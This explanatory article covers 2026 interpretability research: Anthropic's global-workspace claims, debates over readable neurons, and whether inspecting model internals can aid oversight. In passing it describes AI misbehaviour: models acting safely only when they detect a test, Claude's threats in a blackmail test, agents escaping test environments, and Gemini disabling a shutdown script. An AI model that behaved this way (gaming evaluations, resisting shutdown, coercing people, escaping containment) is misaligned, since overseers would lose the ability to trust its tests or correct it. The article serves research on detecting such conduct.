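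In their first draft, they objected that Anthropic had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for something similar. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input patterns. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to that of one country or the other.

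Sceptical retellings can also leave out qualifications. Dehaene and Naccache kept their original heading, "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated", and added the new result underneath. AXR Lab, a newsletter critical of the consciousness framing, quoted the heading without the new result and concluded that Claude has no equivalent of ignition.

The other two commentaries appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They point out that "global workspace" can refer to claims of different strength. The weakest is that Claude has some representations it can report and reason with, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared machinery controlling what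 enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, connecting specialised modules and sending the same information to all of them. The paper offers no evidence of such modules, but readers who look up the theory will probably assume Claude has them.

Butlin and colleagues still consider this the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, though they remain very uncertain whether the models experience anything. In the third commentary, Nanda offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace and calls it the least interesting of the paper's claims.

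### Is the result built into the method?

Erik Hoel, who studies consciousness, points out in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the Jacobian lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model says. These patterns make up the J-space. Suppose a theory holds that Claude is conscious of whatever is in its J-space. The obvious test is to ask Claude what it is thinking about and compare its answer with the J-space. But the J-space consists of the things Claude is disposed to say, so the two will usually agree whether or not Claude is conscious, and a theory that no result could contradict tells us very little.

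This is a good objection to treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness. It also weakens the evidence on report, where Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some connection by construction. It weakens the evidence on reasoning much less. Hoel asks how reportable information could fail to be involved in internal reasoning, and Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* describes an example. Claude explained its arithmetic with the method taught in schools, while its network did something quite different. Claude could therefore have had one set of patterns for talking and another for working things out, but in the two-step questions the same patterns served both purposes.

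Hoel also doubts that the workspace has clear boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues place it in the middle layers, between an early stage that processes the input and a late stage that prepares the next word. They admit that their choice of where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc". Someone else's similar analysis of a range of open models did not clearly show the three stages, though Hoel warns against relying too heavily on this result. Nanda's team found blurred, overlapping stages in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers exaggerated its sharpness. Their paper's title refers to language models in general, but the evidence for distinct stages is strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

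### From "soccer" to "conscious"

The experiment in which Claude named soccer when asked to think of a sport can help distinguish claims that the retellings tend to conflate.

| Claim | What it would take to show it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The lens lists "soccer" just before Claude answers | A reading | Shown |
| Swapping the pattern for "rugby" changes the answer | An intervention | Shown, and it usually works for other items |
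| Claude is thinking of soccer | Evidence that Claude can hold the concept and use it, as well as say the word | Not shown by this experiment, but others support it in a limited sense |
| Claude is conscious | A well-supported theory of which functions, if any, produce experience | Not shown |

Most of the confusion is about the third claim. Anthropic presents the swap as changing the sport Claude was thinking of, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude had chosen a sport any earlier than the last position before its answer. The researchers read the lens at that position, and the pattern they swapped was by definition one that makes the model more likely to say "soccer". The result would be the same if Claude had done no thinking beforehand and was just about to say the word.

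Other experiments can distinguish a thought from a word Claude is about to say. When researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruit while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens but not in the text. In another test, they told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its mind, and they added the "lightning" pattern while it read the question. Claude named lightning only when its answer reached the point of identifying the thought. In the spider experiment, Claude used a concept that it never needed to say. If "thinking of" something means holding a concept ready to report and use, Claude can do it.

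Whether the fourth claim is true depends on what a person means by "conscious." There is fairly good evidence that some of Claude's information is access conscious. Dehaene and Naccache would say that this is the only kind of consciousness, but many philosophers and scientists disagree, and none of the experiments could settle the matter.

In one experiment, suppressing the J-space made Claude's language flat and mechanical both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general, whether or not there is any experience behind the words.

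### The case for and against words like "thought"

Mental words like "thinking" are useful because they are short and everyone understands them. "Claude was thinking about citrus fruit while it copied the sentence" takes a moment to read. Most people would learn nothing from the literal version: "The activations had a large component along a direction that, averaged over many texts, raises the probability of 'orange'."

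Describing a model in mental words can also help people make good predictions. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and Claude does something similar. When Claude was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

The comparison with people also suggested experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a test of conscious control in which a person has to resist an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Suppressing the "France" pattern in the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France.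 A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective argued that the workspace framing adds no predictions, since any network that chains steps efficiently should reuse its intermediate results. The France experiment is a reasonable reply, because efficiency alone gives little reason to expect that difference.

The main argument against mental words is that they imply untested claims. When Claude failed to suppress a thought, "damn" often appeared in the lens. Anthropic writes that this is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". Perhaps it is, but people often swear when they fail at something, and a model trained on their writing could associate the two without monitoring itself. The company's summary describes no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. A reader may also imagine that Claude is frustrated, which would be a further claim.

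Mental words can also lead readers to wrong predictions. After the language swap, Claude would tell someone that the Spanish passage was French, and would answer questions about the language accordingly. But it did not try to continue the passage in French, and it still detected the change of language when researchers inserted a French sentence. A reader told that Claude "thought" the passage was French could wrongly expect it to continue in French, as a person who thought so presumably would.

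Avoiding mental words doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hoel suggests that the J-space could just be a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output. This description sounds more cautious, but it leaves out the main finding that changing the patterns changes the reasoning.

Writers can reasonably use ordinary words such as "thinking of" if they describe the experiment alongside them and mention where the comparison fails. Astral Codex Ten does something like this when it says that a model will "try" to "evade" a detector during training, then explains that the process is more like connections rearranging themselves.

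"Conscious" is a much worse choice, because readers lose its technical meaning once someone repeats the word without the definition. Butlin and colleagues note that "cognitive access" means much the same as "conscious access" without mentioning consciousness. If Anthropic had used that term throughout, journalists would have had less reason to write about conscious machines, but they might also have written less about the research.

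### A company describing its own product

Anthropic built Claude, ran the experiments, wrote the summary, made the video and chose the commentators. Hoel thinks the impression that Claude might be conscious benefits the company by attracting talented staff and encouraging customers to become attached to the chatbot. AXR Lab considers the technique useful but sees little point in calling it a global workspace, "except for vibes, and perhaps marketing".

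Neither offers evidence about the company's motives, but the effect on the public doesn't depend on them. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI make people more likely to believe in AI consciousness just by raising the question. People readily see minds in systems that use language, and hardly anyone wonders whether AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious. The same article cites a 2024 survey in which most users of language models saw at least a possibility that the models were conscious. It also reports that Claude's standing instructions included being open to conversations about the subject. Claude's stated uncertainty about its own consciousness therefore partly reflects company policy, even if a user takes it as a spontaneous confession.

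However, Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on Claude, including Claude's threats in the blackmail test. Anthropic also released code and published commentaries that dispute parts of its interpretation. It showed drafts to outsiders and ran new experiments in response, which is much of what a journal's reviewers would have asked for.

The published commentaries were a weaker test of the paper than they could have been. Supporters of rival theories gave feedback on the paper, but the only neuroscientists with a published commentary were two developers of the theory it supports. Dehaene also acknowledges using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary, which is an assessment of Claude.

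Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be careful about decisions that outsiders can't check, such as which examples from Claude to publish, but it is a poor reason to reject the swap experiments, which other people can try on open models. Nanda's team had mixed results on Qwen. They reproduced the experiments on report and silent concentration, with weaker effects, and one on translation. Their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of their own mistakes or because Qwen is a less capable model. To find out which, they would need to run the same tests on Claude, which only Anthropic can do.

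## The 2026 dispute over whether neural networks are already readable

Three months after the workspace paper, the press reported a broader claim about seeing inside neural networks. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a very long essay arguing that networks are much easier to read than the field believed. Cammarata labelled it an informal "working hypothesis". The claim concerned models that anyone can download, so outsiders could test it.

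Cammarata was arguing against a view he had helped establish. He and Chris Olah had worked on the "Circuits" programme, which supplied the best-known evidence for superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If the neurons already have clear meanings, researchers can study them directly, without a sparse autoencoder and the errors it adds.

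### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network had put the two together only because they didn't interfere with each other, and could just as well have paired cats with something else. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

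If the neuron detects a V shape, it should also respond to a V on a shirt collar, whereas arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect that. But under either explanation, no one can tell from the neuron alone whether a picture shows a cat or a car.

Cammarata also revisited the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. He and Olah found it in 2019 and assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a better argument than the V shape because it concerns what the network does with the information, not just whether a person can see a resemblance. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The arithmetic of superposition still works, so networks could pack features this way, but the best-known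 example in a real network may have been a mistake.

In place of arbitrary packing, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization". A neuron begins with one pattern and grows related offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model developed like this:

1. It detected the letters "iy".
2. It grew to detect "diy".
3. It grew to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

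Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Its history shows how each meaning led to the next.

With enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things, much as people found patterns in sentences selected using random directions inside BERT. Tracking a neuron through training reduces this risk somewhat, because "diy" has to appear during training and not only in the researcher's explanation.

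### An old image model, rebuilt

Cammarata's best experimental evidence also comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look even worse. He then added changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the improved version, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret and the rest of the model broadly legible.

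The improved model had no more neurons than the original, so a simple shortage of neurons is a poor explanation for why single neurons in the original responded to unrelated things. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons were the cause, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons of this kind. He found instead that they had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

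Anyone can browse this model online and judge, without specialist training, whether a set of pictures belongs together. Language models are harder to judge by eye and represent a much wider range of things, so a percentage from an image model does not automatically apply to them.

### Ninety per cent of what?

In 2023, most neurons in language models seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic's researchers scored a small model's neurons on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers can't yet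 explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The criteria also differ, so the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

The 90% figure is a share of neuron poles, which is a weaker claim than 90% of neurons. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the audit counts each sign as a separate pole. A neuron that responded to chess when positive and to soup when negative could therefore count as two clean poles, although most people would call it polysemantic. Counting the signs separately makes sense because they push the rest of the network in opposite directions.

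The figure also depends on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations. Qwen's neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and its neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Counting these weak activations gives each neuron more related meanings. The audit also wrongly listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated, because the neuron was predicting the word "boat" and the audit's tool used only the text before each word.

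Cammarata writes in a long note that a single score isn't very important. The essay has one because early reviewers felt "unanchored" when it was taken out.

### What the November studies measured

The essay promised technical results, and Goodfire published some on 10 November. Both this work and a later study from Anthropic concern neurons in a layer's feed-forward network, whose contribution to the running list of numbers is a sum:

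m(l) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here a₁ is the first neuron's value at the current token, and w₁ is a fixed pattern that the neuron adds in proportion to that value. If the value is negative, the neuron adds the opposite pattern. A researcher can therefore interpret a neuron by what activates it (which determines a) or by what it pushes the model towards (which depends on w).

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, or experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. They ran three kinds of test:

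1. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero at every step. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.
2. They traced what activated each neuron and what used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.
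3. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

These predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison for a specialised neuron, because a random passage rarely mentions Colorado. A stricter test, on which a description can't score well just by sounding plausible, switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. It then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

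The paper's claim is more limited than the one in the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that the descriptions work best for strong activations. A neuron has most of its influence when its value is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, so most of the time its effect is weaker and the description fits less well.

The Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), appeared on 23 November. Jasmine Shone worked on it in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap is at Anthropic. They interpret neurons mainly by the outputs the neurons push the model towards. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but both times it makes the model more likely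 to say "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure apparently doesn't include neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. It could also miss a second concept that no single token expresses, because they read the neurons' patterns with the Jacobian lens.

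They also addressed two older objections to studying neurons. The first was that the same pattern might mean different things at different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. The second was that a fact seems to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represented related concepts.

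| Study | What makes a neuron "interpretable" | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, October | Each sign of its value has one main job, allowing for related offshoots | About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B |
| Tigges and colleagues, November | It has few functions, and a short description predicts its strong activations | 95% accuracy against random text, and 73% of repairable damage recovered |
| Shone and Dunlap, November | It pushes the model towards one concept at a time | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

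These percentages measure different things, so none confirms another. The John neuron, for example, could fail a test based on its inputs and pass one based on its output. But the studies agree that researchers gave up on neurons too early, a view others had reached before the essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits.

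All such results need to be compared with results from something meaningless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues report that popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues do include random directions among their baselines. Readers would want to know how a figure like 90% compares with the same audit's result for meaningless directions.

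### Two readable neurons, two different models

Even if every neuron had a correct description, researchers might not understand the model. Suppose two models each have a neuron h, which equals 1 when a request is harmful, and a neuron t, which equals 1 when the text looks like a safety test. Both neurons are otherwise 0, and both are perfectly readable. Model A refuses when h is 1. Model B refuses when h + t − 1 is above zero, which happens only when both neurons are 1.

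| Situation | h | t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a safety test | 1 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request in ordinary use | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless request in a safety test | 0 | 1 | Complies | Complies |

The two models have the same neurons with the same descriptions, but Model B behaves well only when it detects a test. To tell the models apart, an auditor has to find out how the neurons combine. This example involves only two neurons, but a real model involves vastly more.

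In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models to estimate how many neurons each had to keep at every token for the loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

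A person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one second each, and that would cover only a single token. If 3% of the neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen, that would leave more than 8,000 neurons unexplained. AI agents can read the descriptions much faster, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe their summary.

The same group found that Goodfire's headline figure for sparsity leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is active for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but the proportion is about 18% when the shared expert is included. A more efficient selection reduces that to 12%. The model is still sparse at either figure, but less sparse than the abstract suggests.

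testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another post on LessWrong, raises a different problem. Safety researchers most want to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, so it matters which texts Goodfire used. The blogger suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. He or she also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. NLA descriptions failed a similar test when Karvonen and colleagues gave them to Claude Opus 4.8.

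Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running list of numbers that all layers add to, but not in the neurons, because it is much more necessary in the list and having it everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need lenses or autoencoders to read the activations that pass between layers.

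Specialists can already put the neurons to some practical use without understanding the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

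### Enthusiasm and objections

The first reactions came before any of the November evidence. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. The timing probably helped its reception. Over the summer, the public had learned that groups of AI agents from leading companies had escaped their test environments and caused disruption on the internet, often without the companies noticing. Many people in the industry wanted better ways to monitor their models, and the essay gave them hope of getting some.

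Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. The charge that it was a hunch is weaker now that two groups have published measurements. His other criticism mostly holds, because finding hidden behaviours with somewhat less effort falls far short of knowing how a large model will act.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily conflict, because Cammarata was counting parts with a recognisable job, while Hilton was estimating how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. In the two-neuron example, someone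 could score 100% on Cammarata's measure without knowing which model refuses what. Hilton's number is best read as "almost none", since there is no standard unit for understanding a network.

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. His team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Readable neurons would make reverse-engineering more attractive, but a team that doubts complete explanations are achievable could accept most of Cammarata's evidence without changing its strategy.

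In reply, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This brings him close to his critics on the question most relevant to safety, though he still thinks the result should give hope to a community that has had little of it. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far good descriptions of a network's parts will help explain the whole, which the November studies don't settle.

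### Goodfire's commercial position

Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Readers of the October coverage could hardly have taken these talks into account.

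This is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is more of it here than there was for Anthropic's workspace paper. Arora and colleagues had reached a related conclusion nine months earlier, and Shone and Dunlap published theirs while at a rival of OpenAI. Because Goodfire used open models, inneratom-ai could repeat Goodfire's sparsity test and correct the figure. Cammarata's claim that models with trillions of learned numbers look similar will be harder for outsiders to check, since few outsiders have machines that can run a model that large.

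### What a careful reader could have concluded

Most people learned of the essay through a headline. Two Chinese technology outlets published stories the day after it appeared, with headlines that turned its percentages into claims about AI in general.

| Published wording | What Cammarata had reported |
|---|---|
| AI is "not a black box" and 99% of neurons are clearly visible | 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer of one rebuilt image model |
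| The functions of 90% of neurons can be explained | One main job for about 90% of neuron poles, in a preliminary audit of one language model |

The wording in the upper row comes from 雷峰网's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!", 2026) and is false if taken literally. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) included the 90% claim. Its headline opened with the question of whether AI was about to crack the black box, but the article began more cautiously, with the finding that large networks may be far easier to understand than people had thought.

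IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (20 October 2026) attributed the claim to Cammarata in its headline. Its subheading added that Nanda thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far, so readers knew straight away that an expert disagreed and what the disagreement was about. However, the subheading also called the dispute a "fight", which is a strong word given that Nanda found the work interesting and Cammarata accepted that it had limits.

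A non-specialist who read the MIT Technology Review story could have reached a sensible view from what the researchers agreed on. Cammarata and his critics all accepted that the essay was not a full solution, so there was no reason to think that companies could now see what their models were planning. His critics mostly questioned what readable neurons would achieve, which made it plausible that many neurons are easier to read than researchers had believed. The essay was labelled a "working hypothesis" and technical results were promised for later, so readers had good reason to wait before believing any particular percentage.

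Such a reader could not tell whether 90% was the right figure for language models, and neither could most specialists. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a study to test the figure.

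## Whether readable internals would improve public oversight of AI

Much of the interest in reading neural networks comes from the hope that it will help outsiders hold AI companies to account. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that warnings about deceptive AI rested on theory because nobody had caught a model "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts in real use. He said this made it hard to rally support for reducing the risk, since some people found the theory compelling and others found it laughable. If researchers could show what happens inside a model, the public might find the dispute easier to judge.

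For readable internals to improve public oversight in this way, four premises have to hold:

1. Researchers can read a model's internals well enough to reveal unsafe tendencies.
2. People outside the company can check the reading.
3. Members of the public who can follow the reading judge AI better.
4. Better public judgement changes what developers and governments do.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41%. But oversight could improve even if some premises fail. For example, a regulator could act on a finding that hardly anyone else understands, which would make the third premise unnecessary.

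### Amodei's scan and Hendrycks's objection

Amodei wants a checkup for models, like an MRI scan, that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. His main reason is that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceitful. He compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams searched for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

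Researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Dario Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, they had found at most about 3%. He still said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan of models' internals within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

There are years left to reach the goal, but results published in 2026 fall far short of it. Even with an NLA, auditors usually failed to find a planted motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers "how well we can look inside" a model important for keeping control of it, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

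Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, thinks the field has been pursuing the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They also argue that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

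The argument from size is strong against explaining a whole model but much weaker against answering one question about it. For example, the question of whether a model treated a conversation as a test has a short answer, even if the mechanism behind it is complicated. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a short explanation keeps the general pattern and leaves out the exceptions, and many safety failures are exceptions.

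Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is that the returns on a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended spending less on such work.

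That verdict looks too harsh now that NLA descriptions have helped Anthropic trace Opus 4.6's Russian answers to their cause, even if a method requiring fewer resources might have done so too. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, which also involves looking inside models. Researchers find a pattern spread across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthen or weaken it without tracing the circuit that produces it. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how much detail researchers should try to recover.

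### Nanda and DeepMind settle for less

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a response to Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda rejected his earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. That belief is attractive because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, while faking its internal processing seems much harder.

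Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 that researchers will not understand everything in a model, and that deception could be in the part they don't understand. He doesn't think any other method can offer a guarantee either, so he wants several imperfect safeguards used together. He once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

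His team at Google DeepMind took a similar position in December 2025, when it gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a safety problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

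The researchers used a crude method, described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). They compared the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The 8% showed that the 0% was no reason for confidence, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since the researchers had altered its internal state and the scenarios were still artificial.

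DeepMind's other main example required no access to internals. Researchers asked Gemini to solve a series of mathematics problems and warned that it would shut down before finishing. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, Gemini always complied. Anyone who could read that reasoning and edit the prompt could have done the same.

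Critics attacked the new approach from both sides. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, warns that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on some metric, only research that scores well will survive, even if it explains nothing. A comment under DeepMind's announcement, apparently by Hendrycks, called the failure of the older programme "entirely foreseeable". Nanda does not seem to have changed his mind since, even after Cammarata's essay on readable neurons.

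The Sonnet 4.5 audit is good evidence for a modest version of the first premise, that looking inside a model can expose an unsafe tendency that did not show in its behaviour during tests. No method can yet show that a model has no such tendency, which is what a worried public would most like to know.

### Internal evidence in system cards

In 2026 Anthropic made evidence from its models' internals a regular part of its system cards, the long documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations).

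Anthropic went further in April, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, reports that Anthropic also searched the activations for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then studied whether suppressing those signs changed its behaviour.

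In the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, this kind of evidence produced a percentage. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure:

1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour.
2. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 1 means no sign of it, and scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness had no visible connection to what the model did.
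3. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that reach this level.

The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure does not show that the newest model behaves well mainly because it suspects a test, or that Anthropic can now detect the problem and has it under control, though a reader might conclude either. cheema complains that the card's wording leaves it unclear how common test awareness was, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

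Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misconduct in ten, and that awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made in 430 others. If that awareness had no effect on misconduct, the total without it would still be ten. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved as often in those 430 transcripts as in the remaining 570, the total would be about 18. If the awareness was all that prevented misconduct in each of the 430, the total would be 440. To find out where in this range the true total lies, someone has to suppress the awareness and run the audit again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

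### Who can repeat the measurement

Outsiders can check some kinds of evidence in a system card much more easily than others.

| Evidence | What an outsider needs to check it | Who has that |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | The test and the ability to send the model prompts | Many customers and evaluators |
| A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" | The model's activations and the trained autoencoder | The developer |
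| Test awareness in 43% of transcripts | The transcripts, the internal readings and the judge's instructions | The developer |
| Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | The card itself | Anyone with the time and background |

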